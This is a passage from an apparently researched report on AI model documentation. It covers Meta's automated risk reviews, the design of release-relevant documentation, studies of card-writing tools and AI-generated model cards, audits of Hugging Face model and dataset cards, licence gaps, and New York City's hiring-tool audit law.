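The reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. If 90% of reviews count as low-risk, a lot also depends on who or what assigns that label, because a product team that doesn't notice a new kind of risk won't ask a person to look at it.

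The case for some automation is reasonable. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated work but needed human checks. Reviewers who no longer approve new button colours can spend more time on a chatbot for teenagers, provided the company keeps enough reviewers.

In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people who worked on risk, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would now review low-risk updates, with people auditing its decisions later, while people would continue to review products with high or new risks. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, said the cuts were made because technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025). Another likely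 reason, according to reports cited by The Week, was that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down products.

If those reports are accurate, the reviewers had affected releases, at least by delaying them. The reports don't show whether the delays made products safer. Product reviews weren't entirely Meta's choice, because the company has been under agreements with the US Federal Trade Commission since 2012 over its handling of personal data.

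By March 2026, AI was doing a first pass in most of Meta's risk and compliance reviews. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year and wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". The AI fills in parts of the documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals for problems, sometimes while engineers are still writing the code. Experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases.

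Engineers can fix a problem more easily if it is found while they are writing the code than after testing. But when software fills in the form, the team has less reason to stop and think, which is why Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets. The software could make the documents more complete but leave the people responsible for them less familiar with their contents.

Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for them. The post also omits what share of reviews Meta has automated, how often its experts overturn the AI's decisions, and whether they check every decision or only a sample. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026), sent in August, repeated the 90% figure and raised concerns about automated approval of changes that could affect what voters see.

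Audits could show whether the AI is missing serious problems, but only if they check enough cases. Suppose Meta conducts 20,000 reviews a year and AI clears 18,000 of them without human review. If it misses a serious risk in 1% of those, 180 risky products or updates would launch. An auditor who checks 50 of the cleared cases at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of the mistakes (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Checking 500 raises the chance of finding at least one to more than 99%.

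Human reviewers also make mistakes, so Meta would need to compare their performance with the AI's. Before launch, it could send a random sample of proposals to both the AI and experienced reviewers, without showing the reviewers the AI's verdict, and record which serious risks each missed. An audit after launch can still lead the company to fix or withdraw a product, but people will already have been using it.

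## Designing documentation that can change a release

A company that wants its paperwork to affect releases has to build it into the way people decide on them. The studies of checklists and internal reviews suggest a procedure with seven steps:

1. Choose the decision that the document is for.
2. Name the person who keeps the document accurate and the person who will use it to decide.
3. Tie each claim to a test.
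4. Set the limits before anyone sees the results.
5. Give somebody the power to delay, restrict or cancel the release.
6. Record every exception.
7. Update the document when the system changes.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure in an experiment. Studies of companies support some of the steps, and the others are only reasonable inferences.

### The evidence for each step

Choosing which decision the documentation should inform helps a team work out what to include. A hospital considering buying a model needs error rates for patients like its own, while an engineer who wants to build on the model may care more about its licence. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, redesigned model cards around one decision, which AI models to give people access to. Staff had found that neither ordinary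 model cards nor companies' system cards served this purpose. The new cards also give people who request a model and people who judge the request a shared reference. Fontys hadn't yet tested whether using the cards improves anyone's judgement, so any such improvement is an inference.

In interviews, practitioners often didn't know who was responsible for documentation, or who could decide whether to go ahead after a bad test result. This is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that naming those people on a form would solve it. Knowing who will read the documentation should at least make it easier to choose the right level of detail, which Winecoff and Bogen list among the main decisions in designing documentation.

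Tying a claim to a test means giving the model version, data and code behind each figure, so that a reviewer can rerun the test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance model providers claimed and what other people got. That is a good reason to check claims, but no test can settle whether a hospital should let software decide who gets a kidney. For a question like that, the document should give the reasons and name the person who accepted them.

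The recommendation to set limits in advance is also an inference, since no study described here compares teams that set limits early with teams that set them late. Without them, a team that has just seen a 14% error rate can easily persuade itself that 15% was always acceptable. Some participants in Balayn and colleagues' study of fairness toolkits did something similar when they declared a model satisfactory on measures they had picked arbitrarily. Limits can also be badly chosen, so a company needs a way to revise them openly before the next test.

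Of these steps, giving reviewers the power to block or restrict a release has the best evidence from real releases. Google's ethics committee could turn down a lending project, and Microsoft's panel could restrict a product that imitates voices. Ethics staff without such authority had to rely on persuasion. However, these accounts come largely from people describing their own work and have no comparison group.

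The recommendation to record exceptions is also an inference. Launching a product that has missed a limit is sometimes right. After an earthquake, for example, a mediocre translation tool may be much better than none. The record should include who allowed the exception, why, with what safeguards and until when, so that someone can count how often exceptions are made. If managers grant them to nine out of ten launches that miss a limit, the company rarely enforces that limit.

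Practitioners at many companies report that models change faster than people can update the records, so documents clearly go out of date. The fix is much less clear. A sensible rule is to require teams to update the documents and rerun the tests after events such as a new model version, new training data or a new group of users.

### What developers at a start-up chose to do

This work takes time that a small company may prefer to spend on its product. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied which governance tasks developers at an AI start-up thought were worth the effort. The company makes training and support software for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products weren't high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare for the Act's high-risk rules in case they applied later.

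The researchers drew 14 requirements from the text of the Act. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner discussed them in a 90-minute workshop, the most time the company's leaders felt they could spare. In small groups, they wrote down what the company already did to meet each requirement and what it could do next. Everyone then discussed each proposal's value and the work it would take until they agreed where to place it on a chart.

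The team rated logging as high value and high effort. It rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as low value and high effort, which put them in a corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe in detail what the company did about three of the requirements over the next eight weeks.

| Requirement | Team's verdict | Work done | Result |
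|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | High value, high effort | About 32 person-hours | Logging in the live product |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | High value, low effort | About 2 hours | A written check, with no change to the product |
| Technical documentation | Low value, high effort | About 8 hours | Diagrams of the software's structure, with other documentation still to do |

Developers liked logging because the same records helped them with debugging. Customers often described errors incompletely, but with the logs, one engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." Even so, the developers nearly had to drop the task to meet a deadline. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed them only one more day because a longer delay could have made a customer's delivery late. They finished in time, but the logs identify only the customer's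 organisation, while the Act requires certain high-risk systems to record the individuals who verified the results.

The check on telling users about AI showed that the chatbot's name, icon and opening message already made the use of AI obvious, so the company only had to document this.

The developers rated the diagrams' benefits beyond compliance as negligible and worried about the work of keeping the diagrams current. They also saw little point in formal risk management, because they already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code. Legal uncertainty also discouraged them, since the European Commission hadn't yet published the simplified documentation template it was required to provide for small companies.

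Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a requirement if they can see how it helps users or themselves, and tend to treat it as box-ticking if it seems to help only auditors. This is a reason to tell the people filling in the documentation who will use each answer and for what. But developers aren't the best judges of documents meant for outsiders, because an auditor may need a diagram of something the developers already know.

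The study covers eight people at one company, which already had certifications in information security and AI management. Jarvers, who designed the workshop and helped to run it, was also the company's AI governance officer and so had a professional stake in the workshop's success. Participants put their names on the surveys, so some may have given positive answers out of politeness to a colleague. Positive comments, such as one participant's remark that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", are therefore weak evidence.

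The researchers took some precautions. An outsider helped run the workshop and took independent notes, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the company. Some of the results were also unwelcome to a governance officer. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources.

The finished logging system is better evidence than the survey answers, but the team had already planned to install the logging tool for debugging. So the workshop probably didn't cause the installation, though it may have made it happen sooner or widened its purpose. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos don't report that any of the three tasks led the company to delay, restrict or cancel a release.

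### A tool that prompts developers while they code

Developers might write more about possible harms if something reminded them to while they were building the model. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool to do this. To see what developers were already publishing, they first examined 102 model cards from Hugging Face, companies and GitHub (a website where programmers share code), and 30 documents that described GitHub models without mentioning model cards. They answered 22 yes-or-no questions about what each one covered.

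Only four kinds of information appeared in more than half of the 132 documents: the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses, and the kind of data it was meant for. About 32% covered uses to avoid, and 35% had some discussion of bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem.

These figures are generous because the researchers counted whether a topic appeared, not how well it was covered. In its ethics section, one company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias and other ethical risks by leaving out demographic data.

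Calling a model's description a "model card" evidently didn't get people to write about harm. Hugging Face had given every description that label and published lessons on how to write one, but only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample discussed ethics or bias.

The researchers' tool, DocML, works inside computational notebooks, files in which data scientists mix code, results and notes. It opens a panel beside the code with the sections of a model card, including one on ethics. Users can see a short explanation of each section and links to good examples, and DocML warns them about empty sections when they export the card. They can also link a section to the code it describes, which makes it easier to check the description against the code.

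Bhat and colleagues randomly assigned eight people to use DocML and eight to work without it, after telling both groups about model cards. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and completing the card for the one they chose, then another 20 minutes building a new model and updating the card.

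| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted errors fixed | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

One of the three people who wrote about ethics described the sensitive information the model used and how the model might affect two particular groups. The other two noted that the model used data on race and ethnicity.

The result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If the same three people would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group 10% of the time. A technical fault also kept one of them from using DocML until the end of the second task, although that person had been asked to watch a video about the tool beforehand.

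DocML didn't help people find the planted errors, and both groups left more than half of them in place. The only DocML user who fixed two errors had hardly been able to use the tool. DocML, which stores the model card's text in the notebook, did help people keep the card and the notebook consistent. Six of the eight people without it corrected the card but left the notebook's own notes unchanged.

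Seven of the eight people in the DocML group used its links to find the relevant code, while several people in the other group scrolled up and down looking for it. This modestly supports linking claims to tests, because a reviewer is more likely to check a figure if the code behind it is one click away, although someone still has to do the checking.

Each session lasted about an hour, and none of the participants had a product to launch. The researchers compared what participants wrote and how they went about it, so the experiment can't show whether DocML would change a release.

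### What automatic card generation can and can't do

A company could have software write model cards instead of prompting people to write them. In 2020, Google released the Model Card Toolkit, a simple tool that puts test statistics into a card. When Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, they found only one project that had used the toolkit to publish a card. They suspect that it gave developers little help with the sections on intentions and ethics.

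Large language models can write those sections too. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) created CardBench, a collection of 4,829 human-written model cards with the papers and code pages behind them, plus some dataset cards. They also built CardGen, a system that searches papers and code pages to answer 31 questions about a model. In a human evaluation of cards for 50 models, CardGen with Claude 3 Opus scored 7.28 for completeness, compared with 1.92 for the human-written cards. The human-written cards scored slightly higher for accuracy, 6.66 to 6.56. Liu and colleagues warn that a generated card may repeat exaggerated claims from a model's paper.

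By 2026, AI could often write a model card without factual errors. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, generated cards for 48 models and found that 54% were entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section. The generated cards differed more from the originals in sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. The model's research paper was the most useful source. Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long, detailed cards, so their system would probably do worse on an obscure model with no paper.

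*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found the same weakness. Ten AI models wrote cards for 2,541 models and datasets, using only research papers as sources. They filled in an average of more than 70% of the expected items in fields such as model details and performance, but fewer than 50% in fields such as ethics and maintenance. The researchers attribute much of the difference to how little the sources contain on these subjects. The reference cards used for comparison were also written by AI, from a wider set of sources, so the benchmark partly measures whether AI systems agree with each other.

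Companies' internal records could make the factual parts of documentation even easier. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's datasets, models, licences and other parts. A team at a large multinational software company found that such a list could supply everything in the company's ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from other companies, software could fill in 40% of the list automatically.

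This could save engineers hours of copying, but any thinking about ethics would have to happen earlier, when somebody writes the list's entries on risks and known biases.

Tools that generate documentation automatically can't recover the reasons for a choice if nobody recorded them. A team might discuss keeping children off its chatbot, decide against it because the product would lose too many users, and write nothing down. The code, test results and research paper would contain no trace of that discussion. An AI asked to explain the choice might write that the team had balanced safety and access, which is plausible but false. A more capable AI would write a more convincing explanation without knowing any more about the discussion. Leaving the field empty would be better, because a reviewer would know to ask the team for its reasons.

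Some systems are designed to avoid empty fields. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that, when it can't find anything about a model's intended uses, limitations or ethical issues, writes an entry based on the cards of similar models. Similar models often share limitations, so this could remind a team of something it had missed. But a reader might assume that the team had considered these risks for its own model, when the software had only adapted warnings written for other models.

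Two AI judges generally preferred the system's cards to those written by human annotators, but two groups of human raters gave the annotators' cards higher average scores. A company that uses AI to review AI-written documents may therefore get higher ratings than its employees would give.

Software should fill in versions, licences and test results, and people should write down their reasons when they make a decision. AI could help them do this, for example by taking minutes or asking the team why it rejected an option.

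### An entry that records a decision

Imagine a company has a classifier that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Before testing it, the company decides that the classifier must not miss more than 10% of cases in any group of patients. The test includes 100 patients over 75 who have pneumonia, and the classifier misses 14 of them.

With only 100 cases, the true miss rate could be quite different from 14%. One common way to calculate a 95% interval, the Wilson method, uses the observed rate p, the number of cases n, and z = 1.96:

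[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.14 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 8.5% to 22%. The classifier has failed the test, but its true miss rate might still be below 10%. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would produce 14 or more misses in about 12% of tests this size. A classifier with a true miss rate of 14% would still pass, with ten misses or fewer, about 16% of the time.

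The company should therefore decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. The simplest rule is to compare the observed rate with the limit, which the classifier fails. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be below 10%, allowing at most four misses in 100 cases. Testing more patients would help under either rule. If the classifier missed 56 of 400 cases, which is also 14%, the interval would run from about 11% to 18%, leaving little doubt that it was over the limit.

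A team in a hurry might write in the model card that the classifier "may perform less well for some groups". That is true of almost every model, and a doctor couldn't tell from it which patients to worry about. A useful entry would be more like this:

> We tested version 2.3 on 4 March. The classifier missed 14 of 100 pneumonia cases in patients over 75 (95% interval 8.5% to 22%). On 12 January, we had set a limit of 10% for missed cases, which the classifier met in all other adult age groups. We had planned to release the product for all adults, but on 9 March, R. Shah, head of clinical safety, approved it only for patients aged 18 to 75. The software will not give a result for older patients. We will test at least 400 more cases in patients over 75 before asking Shah to reconsider. L. Moreau is responsible for updating this entry.

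A hospital can see from this entry which patients the product is for. An auditor can submit an X-ray from an 80-year-old to check that the software refuses it. Anyone who suspects the company moved the limit after seeing the result can compare the entry's dates with the company's other records. The entry also includes the original plan, so a researcher can see that the release changed, but not tell whether Shah would have restricted it without a written limit.

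Shah's decision to withhold the classifier could still do more harm than good if doctors miss 20% of pneumonia cases in patients over 75 and the classifier catches many of the cases they miss. Shah could then allow an exception, provided a radiologist also reads every X-ray, and record the reason and an expiry date. A clear entry lets other people see the decision and challenge it, though it doesn't guarantee that the decision is good.

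### Signs of box-ticking

A manager or auditor can look for signs that transparency documents have become a formality, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different products have the same text about risks | Compare the documents | The products use the same model |
| The form is dated after the launch decision | Compare its version history with launch records | The team wrote up an earlier discussion late |
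| Limits become looser after a bad test result | Compare the dates of the limits and the tests | The original limit was a mistake |
| The system changes but its document doesn't | Compare version numbers | The change was trivial |
| Managers approve every exception and keep renewing it | Count the requests and expiry dates | Teams ask only when they have a strong case |
| Reviews never alter anything | Count the launches that changed after review | Teams fix problems before the review |

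Copied text is easy to find. Liu and colleagues found Hugging Face model cards that were barely modified copies of others. But some similarity is normal, and Toma and colleagues kept only one card per organisation in their sample because cards from the same organisation often share a structure and style. A better sign of carelessness is a copied detail that is wrong for the new system, such as a warning about X-rays in the card for a speech recogniser. Copying may become harder to spot as more teams use AI to write documents, since AI can easily reword a paragraph, though copied dates and decisions are harder to disguise.

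The most serious sign that reviews are useless is that they never change a launch, but an auditor needs many reviews to be sure. If reviewers normally change one launch in ten, and the reviews are independent, 20 in a row would pass without a change about 12% of the time by chance. For 100 in a row, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Before concluding that the reviews are useless, an auditor should also look at earlier drafts and ask the teams whether they changed anything because they knew a review was coming. If they didn't, dropping the form probably wouldn't change what the company releases.

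## How complete and accurate published model and data cards are

Outsiders rarely see a company's drafts or review minutes, but anyone can read the model cards on Hugging Face, and researchers have scored tens of thousands of them. These audits measure completeness fairly well but provide very little evidence about whether the cards are accurate.

### How researchers score a card

Researchers usually take their list of expected items from a template and code each item as absent, partial or full. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi and colleagues had four people code 39 items on the cards of 500 models and used the majority's code for each item. An item counted as partial if the reader had to find it elsewhere, such as in another section or a linked paper.

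One simple formula gives a full item one point and a partial item half a point:

completeness = (full items + ½ × partial items) / expected items

The invented example below applies it to two cards for software that flags threatening messages.

| Item | Card A | Points | Card B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Text classification" | ½ | "Flagging threats in English for a moderator to read" | 1 |
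| Training data | "Messages from various sources" | ½ | Blank | 0 |
| Test results | "96% accuracy" | 1 | "Missed 30 of 100 threats in English" | 1 |
| Limitations | "May contain biases" | ½ | "Do not use on Spanish messages: missed 80 of 100 threats" | 1 |
| Licence | "MIT" | 1 | Blank | 0 |
| Completeness | | 70% | | 60% |

Card A scores higher, and it would score 100% in an audit that gave full credit for any text. But Card B is far more useful to someone deciding whether to use the software. If only four messages in 100 are threats, software that never flags anything is also right 96% of the time, so Card A's test result could be true but useless. The result could also be false, and an auditor wouldn't know, because scoring a card doesn't involve running the model.

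The scores also depend on whether software or people read the cards. Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, used software to check 159,132 models for a standard tag naming their training data, and found it on 14%. They then read the cards of 389 of the most downloaded models themselves. They found some information about training data on 226 cards, but 83 of those didn't use the tag, so the software would have missed them.

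### The 2022 baseline

Later audits often start from *What's documented in AI?* by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, which examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (about 43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that indicated a section. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

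| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they trained a model much more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Only 8% of the completed sections on uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. About 27% of the completed evaluation sections, or 4% of all cards, gave test results. The researchers analysed sentences, so they may have missed results in tables. Most of the results were averages over a whole test set, not the separate figures for different groups that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

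Model-building software automatically wrote the environmental impact section in 542 of the 639 model cards that had one. Those sections aren't evidence that a developer thought about emissions before releasing the model, so the total overstates how many did. The emissions figures may still help readers.

Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with a training section was rising over time, while the shares with most other sections were falling. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers who wrote short cards could have lowered those shares even if existing developers documented their models as thoroughly as before.

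### An experiment with 42 model cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

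Downloads of the 16 models that received cards in the week of 14 November 2022 rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models didn't change significantly. But downloads of the 26 models that had received cards a week earlier rose by only 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise among the comparison models.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this isn't convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both batches, and would have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could also explain the 29% rise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fuller cards attract users, and the researchers call for larger randomised studies.

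The experiment couldn't show whether writing a card leads developers to run another test, fix a fault or hold a model back, because the developers had already released all 42 models and someone else wrote the new cards. Even a clear rise in downloads would show only that more people had adopted the models.

More downloads aren't always a good sign, because a useful card can reduce them. For example, hospitals might decide not to download a model after reading in its card that it is unsuitable for patients.

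### Audits since 2022

Kadasi and colleagues found even less information in the cards of models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. They examined the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 such models, as of August 2024. About 96% of the cards contained nothing about bias, risks or limitations, and 99% contained nothing about uses to avoid. For 23% of the models, users couldn't tell what the output meant, because the model returned labels such as "Label0" and nothing explained which one was positive.

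The 100 most downloaded of the 1,207 models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads. The other 400 models in the sample had almost no users, so the audit is better evidence of the cards people upload than of the cards users typically read.

Kadasi and colleagues also tried to check accuracy by running models on standard collections of tweets, product reviews and financial text. Most models did worse than their cards reported, and the researchers concluded that about 88% of developers overstate their models' performance. The test covered only the minority of models whose cards gave a usable score.

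But almost none of the cards specified which data the developer had used for testing, so the researchers couldn't repeat the original tests or check whether the reported scores were accurate. A model might get 90% on film reviews and 70% on tweets, and a card that reported the 90% would be accurate. The comparison therefore can't show that the developers exaggerated, but it does show that a score on a card is a poor guide to how a model will perform on different text.

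A further test supports the warning about different text. The models' average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments, compared with 0.74 on the cards. The comments were hard to classify, and the people who labelled them often disagreed with each other.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (December 2025) give a much more favourable picture in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They coded whether 100 Hugging Face cards covered each of 11 subjects in detail, superficially or not at all. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, about 65% covered safety testing, and about 60% covered bias and fairness, but many of the entries on safety and bias were superficial.

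They also found that developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Someone comparing cards, or a program searching them for keywords, could easily miss a section with an unusual name. Language models can help by rearranging cards under standard headings. When Toma and colleagues had one do this for 48 cards, the median card lost only 4.5% of its facts.

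Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models, including commercial ones, on a 100-point scale, with 45 points for safety tests and severe risks. Software searched the web for evidence on each model, and three AI models voted on how detailed that evidence was. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, uses information that developers supply. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Several large AI companies scored about 80%, while smaller providers typically scored 40% to 65%.

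These scores measure how much the software could find anywhere online, so a company could score well with a sparse card and a long technical report. Because of how the scores are weighted, a model that only identifies birds in photographs could lose five points if its documentation doesn't discuss chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The researchers don't report checking the AI models' votes against human ratings.

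*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to turn the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into AI bills of materials. The software then scored them for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100.

The total score overstates how much developers documented, because every model received 20 points for basic fields such as the file format and a serial number, whatever its developer had written. On model-card information, models averaged only 19.5%, or about 6 points out of 30. About 39% of the models named a dataset, 17% mentioned technical limitations and 10% mentioned safety risks. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

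Some of these gaps probably come from the software. The software found no information about intended uses for any of the 97,940 models, although Kadasi and colleagues' readers found some on about 15% of a much less popular set of cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the software extracts information may affect which fields appear. The figure of 211 meaningful descriptions may be too low for the same reason.

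It would be easy to mistake the differences between these audits for a trend.

| Audit | Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards, 2022 | Keyword search | 17% had a section on limitations |
| Pepe and colleagues | 389 of the most downloaded, 2023 | Human readers | 19% described possible bias |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 that classify sentiment, 2024 | Human readers | 4% covered bias, risks and limitations |
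| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of various types, 2025 | Three-level coding | About 60% covered bias and fairness |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Software extraction | 17% covered technical limitations |

In the table, reporting of models' faults falls in 2024, rises in 2025 and falls again in 2026. These changes are much more likely to come from the researchers looking for different things in different kinds of cards than from developers changing what they wrote. To find a real trend, the researchers would have to score comparable samples from different years in the same way.

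Like Bhat and colleagues' smaller survey, the audits found that developers are more likely to describe what a model is and how they made it than to describe its faults. This pattern is more reliable than any of the percentages because it appears in every sample and with every scoring method.

### Dataset cards

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that in July 2022 about 40% of the models on Hugging Face had a non-empty card, compared with 28% of the datasets.

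Popular datasets had much more complete cards than obscure ones. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had every section that the Hugging Face community recommends, compared with only 7.9% among datasets with no downloads.

A complete card may still lack the fact a developer needs. For example, someone building a speech recogniser that works equally well for women and men needs to know how many of a dataset's recordings are of women. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who worked with voice data or similar recordings and examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. They found the documentation was fragmented and hard to compare, and often didn't meet practitioners' needs. One interviewee said the balance between men and women was sometimes well documented,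 but "sometimes you just don't find it."

This gap can affect a product, because a developer who doesn't know that a dataset is mostly male has no reason to collect more recordings of women before training. The study is small, but the researchers deliberately chose datasets that differed in purpose, funding and type of speech.

A model card can name a dataset that outsiders have no way to check. Pepe and colleagues give the example of a GPT-2 model whose card lists WebText as its training data, a 40-gigabyte collection of text that its creators never released. An auditor can credit the card for naming the data but can't examine the text for errors or offensive material.

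### Missing and mismatched licences

Only 32% of the 159,132 models that Pepe and colleagues examined declared a licence, which sets out what other people may do with a model or dataset. Among the more popular models in Erfan and colleagues' audit, 73% did. A licence should be one of the easiest items to fill in, since the developer only has to choose one.

Developers who build on a model don't always follow its licence. Permissive licences allow almost any use, while restrictive ones may require anyone who builds on the work to release the result under the same terms. Pepe and colleagues compared the licences of models with those of GitHub projects that used them, and found 707 cases in which a permissively licensed project used a model with a restrictive licence. They call these potential violations because whether a project breaches the licence may depend on the country and on how a court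 interprets the terms.

Even declaring a licence may not be enough, because the popular MIT licence, for example, allows free reuse only if copies include its text and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for both in the files of models and datasets labelled with the MIT licence or one of two similar ones.

| | Included the licence text | Included the text and a copyright notice |
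|---|---|---|
| 1,015 datasets | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 4,077 models | 4.2% | 3.2% |

By comparison, 74.2% of the GitHub applications built on these models had both. Notices are also usually lost as people build on each other's work. Only about 28% of models trained on a dataset with the right text and notice kept the notice, as did only about 6% of applications using a model that had them.

A card that lists its licence as "MIT" would get full marks in an ordinary completeness audit. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text and copyright notice, people who reuse the work may fall outside the licence and risk infringing copyright. The practical risk is less clear, since a developer who chooses the MIT label presumably wants people to use the model. But a company's lawyers might reasonably delay a product until someone resolves the doubt, so a missing file could affect a release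 even if the model works.

### Whether thin cards mean that documentation has failed

These gaps aren't proof that model cards fail. Many of the models are probably hobby projects or students' exercises, and a student doesn't need to publish a fairness analysis of a practice model. At least half of the 159,132 models in Pepe and colleagues' data had no downloads, and three-quarters had five or fewer.

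Some expected items also don't apply to every model. Pepe and colleagues found no discussion of bias in the documentation for any of the 62 reinforcement-learning models (which learn by trial and error) in their sample, but there may be no bias to document in a model that learns to play a simple video game.

More widely used models tend to have better cards. *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, by Jones, Jiang and colleagues, found a strong correlation between a model's popularity and the quality of its documentation. Among the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues studied, the correlation between card completeness and download rank was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. An average that counts every model equally therefore understates the quality of the cards most users see.

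Hobby projects can't account for all the gaps, because many widely used models also come with little explanation of where they fail. In 2022, 61 of the 100 most downloaded models with cards had no section on limitations. Toma and colleagues selected 1,000 of the most popular models and found that 993 had a card, but only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of ordinary text. Length is a crude measure, though, and a short card can link to a detailed paper.

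Some of the cards that do discuss faults are useful. Pepe and colleagues describe the card of a popular sentiment model, which warns that the model's rating of the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" depends heavily on the country. The model gives a probability of 0.89 that the sentence is positive for France, but 0.08 for Afghanistan. A developer who reads this can test for the problem in their own product.

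Companies may also have fuller internal records, as Winecoff and Bogen point out. A team could find that its model recognizes older people's speech poorly, fix it, write a detailed internal report and then publish a three-line card. An audit of public cards would count this as a failure, even though the documentation had worked inside the company. But a hospital that downloads the model can't use the internal report to check whether the model works for patients over 80. A thin card for a widely used model is therefore good evidence that the developer has served outside readers badly, but it is poor evidence about how the developer decided to release the model.

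Researchers could learn more about those decisions from existing public records. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a model's files and card, so an audit could look for developers who described a fault and then uploaded a corrected model. Interviews with those developers could help show whether writing the card prompted the correction. None of the audits described here did this.

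## What happens when the law requires disclosure

Developers usually write public model cards by choice, and many write very little. New York City made disclosure mandatory for automated hiring tools, and researchers and state auditors have since examined how employers responded.

### What New York City employers must publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. These tools include software that ranks applicants by their cover letters or recommends whom to interview. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

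The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it started using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The software vendor isn't responsible for the audit but can arrange one for its customers.

The main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

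impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

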